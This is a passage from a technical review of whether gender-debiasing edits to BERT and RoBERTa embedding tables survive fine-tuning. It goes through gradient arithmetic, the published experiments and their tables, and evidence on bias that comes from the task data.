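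| Set-up | Can the table pass on a component along v? | Can rows move in other directions? | Can later layers learn the association? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time edit | Yes, once training restores it | Yes | Yes |
| Maintained projection | No | Yes | Yes |
| One-time edit, then frozen table | No | No | Yes |
| One-time edit, then adapters or LoRA | Not unless the developer also trains the table | Not unless the developer also trains the table | Yes |
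| Test-only projection | Only during fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, with the gender component present |

The entries for frozen tables and adapters assume that the one-time edit was a projection along v.

### Which rows can move

Fine-tuning does not push on every row. If iₜ is the token at position t and gₜ is the gradient for the vector there, the gradient for the row of token k is

Σ gₜ, over all positions t where iₜ = k

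*Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) proves this and notes that the sum is zero for a token that does not appear. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) likewise notes that, when training in batches, a row receives no gradient unless its token is in the current batch. This rule applies to the table's use as input. A model that also uses the table to score possible next words can send a gradient to every row, but BERT's inference classifier has no such output step.

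Many fine-tuning datasets use only a fraction of the vocabulary, according to *Vocabulary-level Memory Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023). To save memory, its method copies only the embedding rows for tokens in the dataset into a smaller table, fine-tunes that table, and merges the results back into the original.

An occupation word missing from the task data keeps its edited row in the debiased table. If "actuary" were a single token and never appeared in SNLI, gradients could not restore its gender component. Later layers could still treat actuaries differently because of what they learned about similar words. If the tokenizer splits "actuary", its pieces can appear in other words, so fine-tuning may change their rows for reasons unrelated to actuaries.

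Among the tokens that do appear, common ones get the largest gradients. *Ember* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.976 between how often a token occurs and the squared size of its row's gradient. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that over a training run, the row for one of the rarest tokens accumulates at most about 1/100,000 as much squared gradient as the row for a very common token. Adam reduces the resulting differences in how far rows move, because it takes relatively larger steps where gradients have been small.

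Words such as "man" and "woman" are likely to be among the common tokens, so their rows may move more than those of most occupations. Moving "woman" along v does not by itself restore the original association in the embedding table, because the edited "nurse" has no component along v and their dot product stays the same. For the association to return, either the row for "nurse" must also move, or "woman" must move in a direction where "nurse" still has a component.

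Developers can also freeze individual rows. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a first training stage, on about 3 billion tokens, that updated only the rows for newly added vocabulary. The developers checked afterwards that every inherited row was unchanged, bit for bit. The same technique could protect the rows for occupation words while the rest of the table adapts to a task, although the later layers could still change.

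### How far could a row move?

The settings that Dev and colleagues used for BERT allow a rough upper limit. They fine-tuned on SNLI for three epochs (complete passes through the data) with a learning rate of 0.00003. SNLI has about 549,000 labelled training pairs. They do not give a batch size, but 32 is a reasonable assumption. Radiya-Dixit and Wang, who followed the original BERT settings, list 36,816 steps for MNLI, which matches three passes through its roughly 393,000 training pairs in batches of 32. For SNLI, the same batch size gives

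3 × 549,000 / 32 ≈ 51,500 steps

Adam divides an average of each coordinate's recent gradients by a measure of their typical size, so under steady gradients each step is about as large as the learning rate at most. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, another assumption, its average is 0.000015, and the most a coordinate can move is roughly

51,500 × 0.000015 ≈ 0.8

A token's embedding can move that far only if the token is in every batch and its gradient has the same sign every time. For a token in one batch out of 100, the limit is about 0.08. This is a tenth of the limit for a token in every batch, rather than a hundredth, because Adam takes larger steps for rare tokens.

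Restoring a gender component takes far less movement than this. The average occupation in Bolukbasi and colleagues' word2vec vectors, which all have a length of 1, had a gender component of only about 0.08. Suppose v is spread evenly over BERT's 768 coordinates. If each coordinate of a row moves by only 0.003 in the direction that v requires, the row's component along v changes by

0.003 × √768 ≈ 0.08

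The comparison is approximate because BERT's rows do not all have length 1, but 0.003 is less than half a percent of the limit.

However, the movements have to be coordinated. If the sign of each step were random, a coordinate would typically end about 0.004 from where it started. Nearly all of the coordinates' movements would cancel out along v, leaving a component of only about 0.004. Random variation in training is therefore unlikely to restore much of a stereotype. That would take a consistent push, and the most obvious source is stereotypes in the task data.

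Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step and can affect even rows whose tokens never appear. With a typical decay rate of 0.01, the schedule above would shrink such a row by about 0.8%. This cannot restore an association, because shrinking a vector does not change its direction, so a component of zero stays at zero.

### How far do embeddings move in practice?

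Early measurements found that fine-tuning changed BERT's attention weights only slightly. Radiya-Dixit and Wang measured the angle between the weights before and after fine-tuning on eight tasks, using a scale where 0.5 is a right angle, the value for two unrelated sets of weights. The distances ranged from 0.001 to 0.027, or at most about 5 degrees. MNLI produced the largest change, and the distance grew with the number of training steps. These figures do not include the embedding table.

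Merchant and colleagues compared the vectors that BERT produces at each layer before and after fine-tuning. They took 5,000 tokens, calculated the similarity of every pair in each version of the model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. The layers nearest the input changed very little, which they suggested may be because gradients weaken on their way down from the output. Fine-tuning on MNLI changed the model less than question answering or grammatical parsing did, and even the second-to-last attention layer had a correlation of 0.84. The changes were larger on sentences from the fine-tuning task than on those from Wikipedia.

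Newer studies show much the same pattern. *DeformAr* (2025) fine-tuned models to recognise names of people and places in English and Arabic, then compared their raw input embeddings with the pretrained ones. The cosine similarity was close to 1, though this comparison used one example sentence per language. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found negligible shifts in most of the shallow layers of larger language models. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared all the weights of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models before and after fine-tuning and found cosine similarities between 0.9975 and 0.9999.

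Even small changes can be spread across many parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured the share of parameters that stayed the same to within 0.00001. It was only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and 68.5% to 96% after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Reinforcement learning might therefore disturb an edited embedding table less, but these percentages cover whole models, and the sparse updates reached nearly every weight matrix.

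A row can also move far if training concentrates on it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trained the input row of a newly invented token, starting from the row for "thing". The trained row ended far from "thing" in Qwen and Gemma models, but kept a cosine similarity of 0.77 to it in OLMo. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes over the whole network, so it should move any single row less.

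High overall similarity can also hide changes that matter. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on several tasks, including MNLI, and found that its internal vectors kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the originals. It then used a sparse autoencoder to break each vector down into a small number of active features. After training on MNLI, similarity measured on these features was 0.874 in layer 7 and 0.557 in layer 22.

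The same problem applies to a debiased row. Take a row of length 1 with no component along v, and let fine-tuning restore a component of 0.08, the average for occupations in word2vec. The cosine similarity between the old row and the new one is

1 / √(1 + 0.08²) ≈ 0.997

The edit would be completely undone, but a general measure of movement would show almost no change. A direct test would measure each occupation's component along v before and after fine-tuning, which none of these studies did.

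## What happened when models with debiased embeddings were fine-tuned?

Direct evidence comes mainly from two experiments by one research group. In the 2019 paper, Dev and colleagues kept a projection applied to BERT's embedding table throughout fine-tuning. For *OSCaR*, they edited RoBERTa's table once and then let training change every weight. Both models were more neutral after fine-tuning than models fine-tuned from unedited tables.

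Both experiments compare fine-tuned models that started from an edited embedding table with fine-tuned models that did not. They cannot measure what fraction of an edit's effect survived fine-tuning, because a pretrained model has no classifier for inference, and therefore no neutrality score, until it is fine-tuned.

### BERT with a maintained projection

In an early version of the 2019 paper, Dev and colleagues made their first attempt to debias BERT. They looked for a gender direction by averaging subword vectors and had some success in finding one, but removing it did not make the predictions more neutral.

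They then switched to the embedding table and used "he" minus "she" as the direction. They projected it out either at test time only or during both fine-tuning and testing. As a control, they repeated each procedure with eight random directions and averaged the results.

| BERT | Net Neutral | Fraction Neutral | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.421 | 0.397 | 0.374 | 0.209 |
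| Gender direction, test only | 0.396 | 0.371 | 0.341 | 0.167 |
| Random directions, test only | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.328 | 0.201 |
| Gender direction, fine-tuning and test | 0.516 | 0.526 | 0.501 | 0.354 |
| Random directions, fine-tuning and test | 0.338 | 0.296 | 0.253 | 0.168 |

The maintained projection raised all four measures, and the model's accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs barely changed (90.22% before and 90.23% after). It also gave BERT a higher Net Neutral score than the best edits gave GloVe (0.480) or ELMo (0.488). The model still mislabeled 47% of the bias-test pairs.

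Applying the projection only at test time lowered Net Neutral almost exactly as much as removing a random direction did, so the small drop probably had little to do with gender. The fine-tuned model may have used information from other directions, since the test pairs contain "man" and "woman" but never "he" or "she".

Both procedures apply the same projection at test time, so the gain must come from fine-tuning with the projection in place. A model trained that way cannot learn to use the "he" minus "she" component of the embedding table to predict whether two sentences agree. This is good evidence for keeping the projection in place during fine-tuning rather than adding it afterwards. Dev and colleagues did not try a one-time edit on BERT, so the result is not evidence for or against one.

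The group also ran this experiment before it had a test for valid gender information, so part of the gain could come from the model distinguishing less well between men and women. SNLI accuracy would barely show that loss, because few SNLI pairs depend on gender.

### How much do the scores vary between runs?

Net Neutral fell by 0.023 when Dev and colleagues applied random directions only at test time as a control, and by 0.083 when they also applied them during fine-tuning. The second drop is nearly as large as the 0.095 rise from the gender projection. They call the effect of the random directions negligible, which is a fair description only of the test-only control.

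Removing one random direction out of 768 should make little difference, and in ELMo's first layer it lowered Net Neutral by only 0.003. If it was equally harmless in BERT, the eight random runs amount to eight more fine-tunings of ordinary BERT, and the gap of 0.083 reflects variation between runs. Suppose the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of σ. The gap between one run and the average of eight others then has a standard deviation of

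σ√(1 + 1/8) ≈ 1.06σ

A gap of 0.083 would be unremarkable if σ were about 0.08. If σ were 0.04, the gap would be about two standard deviations, which is unlikely but possible.

The same reasoning applies to the gain from the gender projection. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the gain of 0.095 over unedited BERT is between 0.8 and 1.7 standard deviations for these values of σ, which is weak evidence. The gain over the average of the random runs is stronger evidence, at 0.178, or between 2.1 and 4.2 standard deviations. The projection probably helped, but its effect could be much smaller or much larger than 0.095.

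Noise may not fully explain the low average for random directions. In *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT for natural language inference and tested it on 10,824 pairs of the same kind. The model labelled 38% of them "neutral", close to the 39.7% from the unedited run in the 2019 paper, so that earlier result does not look high by chance.

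SNLI test accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of variation. In the early version of their paper, Dev and colleagues reported that repeated runs of their GloVe and ELMo models often differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points in test accuracy. But the SNLI test pairs resemble the training data, unlike artificial pairs built from sentences such as "The nurse can afford a wagon", so two models can agree on nearly all the SNLI pairs and still treat the artificial ones differently.

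The length of training matters too. *MABEL* (2022), which debiases a whole model by training it on entailment data, tracked scores on the same kind of probe while a classifier learned from SNLI. With BERT, accuracy on the probe started high and fell noticeably during training. This was a linear-probing test, which normally trains only a simple classifier and keeps BERT's own weights fixed. If that was the case here, the score fell even though the embedding table didn't change. A comparison between edited and unedited models is therefore fair only if both have trained for the same number of steps.

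### RoBERTa with a one-time edit

Dev and colleagues published two versions of the RoBERTa results in *OSCaR*. In the first, from 2020, they stated that debiasing the first layer can work if it is maintained during later training. They treated linear projection and OSCaR as maintainable during fine-tuning because both are differentiable, and they applied hard debiasing and INLP only once. In the 2021 version, they applied all four edits once and then let fine-tuning update all the weights.

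| Edit to RoBERTa | 2020: how applied | 2020: Net Neutral | 2020: Fraction Neutral | 2021: Net Neutral | 2021: Fraction Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.364 | 0.329 | 0.349 | 0.321 |
| Linear projection | Maintained | 0.481 | 0.502 | 0.489 | 0.418 |
| Hard debiasing | Once | 0.403 | 0.393 | 0.450 | 0.356 |
| INLP | Once | 0.366 | 0.334 | 0.428 | 0.440 |
| OSCaR | Maintained | 0.474 | 0.498 | 0.566 | 0.588 |

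The 2021 columns are the best available evidence that a one-time edit can survive fine-tuning. Every edit raised both measures, even though fine-tuning could have reversed it. Linear projection raised Net Neutral by 0.140 and OSCaR raised it by 0.217, compared with 0.061 and 0.079 for the same edits on GloVe.

OSCaR ranked first on both measures, but the order of the other methods is less certain. After linear projection, the model gave "neutral" a higher average probability than after INLP (Net Neutral), but "neutral" was its top label less often (Fraction Neutral).

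The 2020 columns seem to support the opposite conclusion. The two maintained edits worked well, hard debiasing worked less well, and INLP had almost no effect. Dev and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had erased most of the INLP edit.

A test without fine-tuning gives that suspicion some support. Dev and colleagues used RoBERTa's edited input embeddings as fixed word vectors in a system that predicts people's professions, and measured the typical gap between men and women in how often the system was right. The gap was 0.19 with the original embeddings, 0.18 after hard debiasing, 0.15 after linear projection, 0.14 after OSCaR and 0.13 after INLP. INLP therefore removed the most bias from the input embeddings by this measure. If INLP then made no difference to a fine-tuned model, either training had restored the information or the later layers had compensated for its absence. However,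 the two tests use different tasks, so a method could do well on one and badly on the other for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

The 2021 results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning routinely erases one-time edits. Erasure should have removed most of linear projection's benefit once the projection was no longer maintained, but the method's gain in Net Neutral rose from 0.117 to 0.140. Its gain in Fraction Neutral fell from 0.173 to 0.097, which could mean that training partly undid the edit. But OSCaR's gain in Fraction Neutral rose from 0.169 to 0.267 after the same change in procedure.

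Dev and colleagues applied hard debiasing and INLP once in both versions, so the results for these two methods should have stayed about the same. But INLP's gain in Fraction Neutral rose from 0.005 to 0.119. Since a score can change that much even when the edit is applied the same way, the differences for linear projection and OSCaR cannot show whether maintaining an edit is better than making it once.

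The unedited model's Net Neutral score varied less. It was 0.364 in the 2020 version, 0.349 in the 2021 version, and 0.338 in a supplementary table. That table has the same Fraction Neutral as the main 2020 table, so one of the two Net Neutral scores may be a misprint. The four gains in Net Neutral in 2021 were each at least 0.079, three times the spread of these baselines, so it is unlikely that all four were accidental.

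The edits reduced ordinary performance only slightly. In the 2020 version, accuracy on the SNLI test set was 91.3% without an edit and between 90.8% and 91.1% with one.

### Was valid gender information kept or relearned?

All four edits had lowered GloVe's scores on SIRT, the test of valid inferences about gender. RoBERTa's scores did not fall in this way in the 2021 experiment.

The 2020 version shows the contrast for each method. The figures here are drops in the average probability of the correct label from the unedited model.

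| Edit | Entailment, GloVe | Entailment, RoBERTa | Contradiction, GloVe | Contradiction, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projection (maintained) | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.070 |
| Hard debiasing (once) | 0.227 | 0.120 | 0.296 | 0.148 |
| INLP (once) | 0.147 | 0.023 | 0.216 | 0.002 |
| OSCaR (maintained) | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.093 | 0.049 |

(The labels "maintained" and "once" apply only to RoBERTa.)

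One explanation is that gender information was still available to RoBERTa's later layers after debiasing. Projection removes one direction from the 768-dimensional embeddings, and "matriarch" and "woman" still have similar embeddings afterwards. A model with twelve pretrained layers can use those similarities, whereas the GloVe system had to learn everything above its word vectors from SNLI alone.

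The other explanation is that fine-tuning put the information back. According to Dev and colleagues, only a very small fraction of SNLI pairs test gender relations, but even 1% of the dataset's 549,000 training pairs would be about 5,500 examples. A pair that describes the same scene with a man in one sentence and a woman in the other is a clear contradiction, so training on such pairs rewards a model for telling the two words apart.

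INLP's results fit the relearning explanation somewhat better. INLP removes dozens of directions, so it should have done more damage than a single projection if the later layers simply used what was left. It did more damage in GloVe, but in RoBERTa it did much less than the maintained projection, which training could not undo. The INLP model behaved almost exactly like the unedited one, drawing the same valid inferences and showing the same stereotypes.

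A list of protected words does not explain this result, because Dev and colleagues took the words in the test sentences off INLP's list so that the method would have no unfair advantage. INLP normally leaves gendered words alone, but here it treated "man" and "woman" like any other words. They filtered the list for hard debiasing in the same way, so it protects "men" and "women" but not "man" and "woman". This kept the test separate from the training lists, but it probably made both methods look worse at preserving gender than they would be in normal use.

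Hard debiasing does not fit the relearning explanation. Dev and colleagues also applied it only once, yet it lost more valid information than any other method. Training could have restored that information too, but restored only part of it.

Relearning could also explain how the 2021 models combined good retention with less stereotyping. If fine-tuning moved the rows for "man" and "woman" apart along the gender direction but left the row for "nurse" alone, the model would recover the distinction between men and women without recovering the link between nurses and women. Part of the edit would survive because the task data restore some associations more strongly than others. This is still a hypothesis, because it depends on how individual rows moved.

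### The frozen-embedding runs

Freezing the edited embedding table during fine-tuning would have been a cleaner experiment, because any stereotype in the predictions would then have come from other information in the table or from the later layers. In a footnote to the 2021 version, Dev and colleagues say they did not freeze it because their preliminary runs had high variance.

When the embedding table is frozen, every run uses the same input vectors, so runs can differ only in how training changes the layers above and the new classifier. Fine-tuning normally starts with random classifier weights and presents the examples in random order. If this randomness alone can change the neutrality score a lot, it can also affect models with trainable tables.

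It is less clear why freezing increased the variation. Training may need to adjust an edited embedding table to work with layers that learned from the original, and some runs may settle on poor solutions if the table is frozen. Earlier studies of BERT found that freezing unedited embeddings hardly affected accuracy, but accuracy may vary less than neutrality. Fine-tuning several models with frozen and trainable tables, both edited and unedited, would distinguish these possibilities.

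### Projecting BERT's later layers after fine-tuning

Projection after fine-tuning can work if applied further up the network. Dawkins and colleagues left the weights of their fine-tuned BERT model unchanged and removed gender directions from the vectors it computes while processing a sentence.

To find the directions, they ran a small set of sentence pairs through the model. The sentences in each pair differed only in gender, and the researchers took the principal components of the differences between the resulting vectors. They then changed each vector h to

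h′ = h − Σ cᵢ(h·gᵢ)gᵢ

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the gender directions. Setting cᵢ to 1 removes a direction completely. In a softer version, cᵢ is the share of the variance that the direction explains, so a less reliable direction has less effect.

The fairness score multiplies the share of pairs that the model correctly labels "neutral" by how often it gives an occupation the same label whether the hypothesis mentions a man or a woman. Ordinary BERT scored 38% on the first and 9.8% on the second, for a fairness score of about 0.04. The table shows the best result for each starting point. Each version also includes projections at all later points.

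| Where the projections begin | Fairness score | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.038 | 88.9% |
| Final sentence vector | 0.123 | 84.6% |
| Layer 12 | 0.137 | 86.8% |
| Layer 11 | 0.649 | 83.7% |
| Layer 11, including its attention step | 0.412 | 84.8% |

Starting at layer 11 raised the share of correct labels from 38% to 80% and the agreement between genders from 9.8% to 81%. Projecting the embedding table only at test time had reduced the share of correct labels from 39.7% to 37.1%.

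The difference probably has several causes. Projecting the embedding table leaves twelve layers that can use any remaining gender information, while projecting at layer 11 leaves only one. The layer 11 directions also came from complete sentences, so they reflect how the model represents gender at that depth, whereas "he" minus "she" captures only part of the difference between "man" and "woman" in the embedding table.

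But starting later than layer 11 did not help. The layer-11 version changes every token's vector, including those of the occupation and the gendered word. The versions that start at layer 12 or at the final sentence vector change only the vector the classifier reads. By then, the model may already have combined the two words into a judgement such as "these sentences contradict each other", and removing gender from that vector does not remove the judgement.

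Some of the success may come from choosing the best of many attempts. Dawkins and colleagues built 74 debiased models, 32 of them with projections starting at layer 11, and the table shows only the best at each level. They recommend choosing the settings on separate development data for each task. A developer who did so would probably get a lower score on new test pairs than the table shows.

SNLI accuracy also fell by more than five percentage points, much more than after an edit to the embedding table, and many other settings did worse. The 16 layer-11 models that used the softer projection on the final sentence vector averaged 81.9% accuracy, compared with 77.2% without it. Dawkins and colleagues did not test whether their models still recognised valid gender relations or compare the gender directions with random ones, so some of the gain may reflect lost information about gender.

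Their results also show why a developer should test debiasing on the finished system. Across the models, bias in the pretrained version had almost no correlation (0.04) with fairness on the inference task. The pretrained bias was measured by how BERT judges whether one sentence plausibly follows another.

### Later tests and missing measurements

Kaneko and Bollegala came closest to repeating the BERT experiment. In their comparison, the first-layer projection raised Net Neutral by only a third as much as in the original, but their unedited model had less room to improve. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the two gains are about the same, at 18% and 16%. However, a partly random version of Kaneko and Bollegala's method did about as well as the projection, so the comparison provides modest support for the original result.

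Their own method is a different kind of test because it changes the pretrained model's weights once, before ordinary fine-tuning. The debiased BERT was still more neutral than the original after training on MNLI, so one-time changes to the later layers can also outlast fine-tuning.

Retraining can hurt a model's performance, though. Kaneko and Bollegala fine-tuned their debiased models on five small language tasks, chosen to limit how much the fine-tuning itself would change the models. After they debiased stereotyped words in the first layer, BERT's average score fell only from 75.8 to 75.0, but RoBERTa's fell from 80.6 to 68.8. The control with partly random words lowered RoBERTa's score further, to 66.5, so the retraining itself seems to have caused the damage. Editing RoBERTa's embedding table directly had lowered its SNLI score by at most half a percentage point.

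*Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (2022) reran Kaneko and Bollegala's method on the first layer, the last layer and all layers, and noted that its results might differ from theirs because of the choice of random seeds. It also found that debiasing layers 1 to 4 was competitive with debiasing the last layer or all layers.

Other studies that edited the first layer did not fine-tune the edited model. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the effect of their edit without further training, and Bhardwaj and colleagues kept BERT's weights frozen. Nobody appears to have independently repeated the one-time RoBERTa edit, although Dev and colleagues published their code.

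The most useful measurement missing from these papers is the size of the occupation words' component along the gender direction after fine-tuning. Someone with the saved models could compute it from the embedding table without further training. If the component stayed near zero in the one-time RoBERTa models, the edit survived fine-tuning. If it returned while the predictions stayed more neutral, the benefit must have come from something the model learned early in fine-tuning, before the component returned. Measuring "man" and "woman" in the same way would test whether training had restored valid gender information through the table.

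A comparison of one-time and maintained projections is also missing. It would need the same model, data and training length for both, with several random seeds for each. The two versions of *OSCaR* come close to this comparison, but they also differ in other ways. Those differences changed the scores of hard debiasing and INLP, even though Dev and colleagues applied these two methods once in both versions.

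## How much of a fine-tuned model's bias comes from the task data?

For RoBERTa, the choice of fine-tuning data affected neutrality more than any edit to the embedding table did. In the supplement to *OSCaR*, Dev and colleagues report training unedited models on two inference datasets, SNLI and the more varied MNLI, and giving them the same neutrality test.

| Model | Net Neutral after SNLI | Net Neutral after MNLI | Fraction Neutral after SNLI | Fraction Neutral after MNLI |
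|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.321 | 0.072 | 0.296 | 0.004 |
| RoBERTa | 0.338 | 0.014 | 0.329 | 0.002 |

After training on MNLI, RoBERTa chose "neutral" for about one pair in 500. It gave that label a probability above 0.5 for almost no pairs, compared with 31.6% of pairs after training on SNLI. Its Net Neutral score was 0.324 lower after MNLI than after SNLI, a larger difference than the 0.217 gain from the most successful edit to its embedding table.

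Dev and colleagues concluded that MNLI contains much stronger implicit gender associations than SNLI, so they used SNLI for their other experiments. They wanted to measure bias in the embeddings, and biased task data would have confounded that measurement. They also thought that MNLI's more complex sentences would add irrelevant information, making a wrong answer weaker evidence of a stereotype.

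This is a sensible way to compare edits, but it leaves out developers whose task data are biased. *OSCaR* reports gains only on the milder dataset and does not report whether any edit helps a model trained on MNLI.

Gender bias may not be the only reason for the near-zero scores. The two sentences in each test pair differ by one word. If a model learned from MNLI to treat nearly identical sentences as entailing each other, it would score close to zero even if it gave the same answers for "man" and "woman". Comparing those answers would distinguish the two explanations, but the supplement reports only the totals.

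Other results on MNLI conflict. *PEFTDebias* (Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal, 2023) reports a Fraction Neutral of 0.02 for BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, close to the RoBERTa result. But Kaneko and Bollegala's unedited BERT, also trained on MNLI, had a Net Neutral of 0.823. The scores must therefore depend on something besides the dataset, such as the training settings or the exact test pairs, but none of the papers explains the difference.

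### Does bias from pretraining carry over?

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", which holds that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. If this is right, reducing bias before fine-tuning ("upstream") should also reduce it in the finished system ("downstream").

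This study and the later ones on the same question added noise to a transformer's embedding table, deleted some of its rows, retrained the model or edited the vectors it produces for sentences. None of them projected a gender direction out of the table, so their results are only indirect evidence about the edits in *OSCaR*.

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. One was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography, using a dataset of more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. The measure of bias for each occupation was

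(share of she/her biographies labelled correctly) / (share of he/him biographies labelled correctly)

The other task was to detect toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. Here, the measure was how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", compared with harmless comments in general. (The formula printed in the paper describes the opposite error, toxic comments that the classifier misses.)

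The researchers then changed the model or the task data and measured how strongly the new pattern of bias across occupations or identity terms correlated with the original pattern.

| Change | Occupations | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining (random starting weights) | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise added to the embedding table | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise added to the embedding table | 0.90 | 0.78 |
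| Sent-debias, at 50 times normal strength | 0.96 | – |
| Equal numbers of she/her and he/him biographies in each occupation | 0.94 | – |
| No comments mentioning identity terms | – | 0.93 |
| No pretraining and no comments mentioning identity terms | – | 0.09 |

Sent-debias is a form of linear projection for the vectors a model produces, rather than for its embedding table. For a vector h and directions v₁, v₂ and so on, it computes

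h′ = h − γ Σ (h·vⱼ)vⱼ

Setting γ to 1 removes the gender components, while setting it to 50 reverses them and makes them 49 times as large. The fine-tuned classifier still had almost the same pattern of bias as before. At every value of γ Steed and colleagues tried, it was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one.

The surgeon result is more informative than the correlations, because a correlation would still be 1 if every gap shrank by half. In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay".

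The noise experiments come closest to editing the embedding table, but they are a poor substitute because noise damages the rest of the table along with the gender direction. With Gaussian noise, accuracy on occupations fell from 86.3% to 78.6%, below the 80.4% of a model with no pretraining.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT. They also added uniform noise to the embedding table or removed pretraining, and again found that downstream bias stayed mostly the same.

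### Two sources, each sufficient

In the unmodified RoBERTa model, bias before fine-tuning was still correlated with bias after it, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected that this was because the pretraining text and the task data contain the same cultural patterns, and they tested this with a regression.

For occupations, upstream bias alone explained about 3% of the variation in downstream bias, but adding the share of she/her biographies in each occupation raised this to 50%. Across all the pretrained models, a 10% increase in that share was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of correct answers. A reduction in upstream bias as large as the one Sent-debias produced for "nurse" was associated with an increase of only 0.5% in that ratio.

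Fine-tuning also seemed to overwrite the model's earlier associations. Steed and colleagues measured how strongly RoBERTa linked each occupation with "he" or "she" before and after fine-tuning. The new associations followed the share of she/her biographies in the task data. Once the regression accounted for that share, the old associations had no detectable effect.

The toxicity results fit their explanation less well. A 10% increase in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% increase in false positives, so the task data clearly mattered. But in the unmodified model, controlling for toxic mentions hardly changed the coefficient for upstream bias (from 0.569 to 0.568), so pretraining seems to have contributed separately.

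The scrubbing experiment supports the same conclusion. When Steed and colleagues removed all comments with the identity terms from the task data, a pretrained RoBERTa model still had nearly its original pattern of bias. It had presumably learned from pretraining how people use words such as "gay". A model without pretraining could learn much the same bias from only a few mentions in the task data. The pattern disappeared only when they removed both the pretraining and the mentions.

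If pretraining and the task data can each produce a bias on their own, removing one source will appear to achieve little. This explains why both upstream debiasing and simple changes to the task data can fail, so a failed upstream edit does not prove that pretraining is harmless.

### Debiasing that partly carried over

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) had more success by debiasing the model while it learned a related task. They trained RoBERTa on one dataset with a penalty for bias, discarded the classifier on top, then fine-tuned the model normally on another dataset.

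For hate speech, they added this penalty to the usual training error:

α Σ φ(w, x)²

Here φ(w, x) is how much the prediction for sentence x changes when the group term w is removed, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty trains the model to make predictions without relying on words such as "Muslim".

The posts come from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The bias scores below come from 77,000 template sentences. Each score is the sum, over 25 group terms, of the gap between the term's false positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is better. F1 measures how well the model detects hate speech.

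| Method | Gab, bias | Gab, F1 | Stormfront, bias | Stormfront, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.0 | 49.6 | 11.5 | 53.7 |
| Ordinary training on the other dataset first | 14.0 | 47.8 | 8.3 | 55.8 |
| Training with the penalty on the other dataset first | 12.2 | 49.9 | 6.9 | 56.4 |
| Embeddings of group terms set to zero | 12.0 | 43.8 | 8.2 | 50.0 |
| Penalty applied during the final task | 4.2 | 43.4 | 3.8 | 51.5 |

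The debiased models ended up less biased than ordinary ones, but most of the improvement came from training on a second hate speech dataset. On Gab, this extra training lowered the bias score from 20.0 to 14.0. Adding the debiasing penalty lowered it further, to only 12.2, and that difference was within the variation between runs. The penalty had a clearer effect when the two training stages used different halves of the Gab data, lowering the score from 17.7 to 10.0.

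The method did not help on coreference resolution. The F1 gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 with ordinary fine-tuning. It rose to 10.5 when the model first learned to predict occupations, and debiasing that first stage lowered it only to 9.3.

One of their comparison methods set the embedding table's rows for group terms to zero before fine-tuning. This reduced bias on both hate speech datasets about as much as the penalty did, but made the models worse at detecting hate speech. On a third dataset, they zeroed the rows for words common in African American English, and accuracy on harmless tweets in that dialect fell from 78.8% to 62.4%, so the edit made the bias much worse. Setting a row to zero is far cruder than projection, because it deletes all the information the embedding table holds about the word.

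Jin and colleagues also tried freezing the debiased model and training only a new classifier on top. This should have preserved the debiasing, but it reduced measured bias in only one of three cases. The bias score fell from 12.2 to 7.8 on Gab but rose from 6.9 to 8.2 on Stormfront, and accuracy in the dialect test fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. The researchers suggest that a frozen model is less able to learn the task and relies on simple, misleading cues instead.

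Agarwal and colleagues debiased BERT by training small sets of added or selected parameters on text with the gendered words swapped. They then froze these parameters and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the task. They wanted to avoid "fairness forgetting", the loss of debiasing when fine-tuning changes all the parameters.

On the occupation task, the gap between men and women was 13.05 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 12.86 after debiasing the whole model first. Prompt tuning, which adds a few trained vectors to the input, lowered it to 11.98, but adapters and LoRA did slightly worse than no debiasing. On MNLI, prompt tuning raised Fraction Neutral from 0.02 to 0.21, while debiasing the whole model left it at 0.02. Freezing can therefore help, depending on which parameters hold the debiasing. Even the best Fraction Neutral score, 0.21, was below the 0.329 that unedited RoBERTa scored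 after training on SNLI.

### Why the findings conflict

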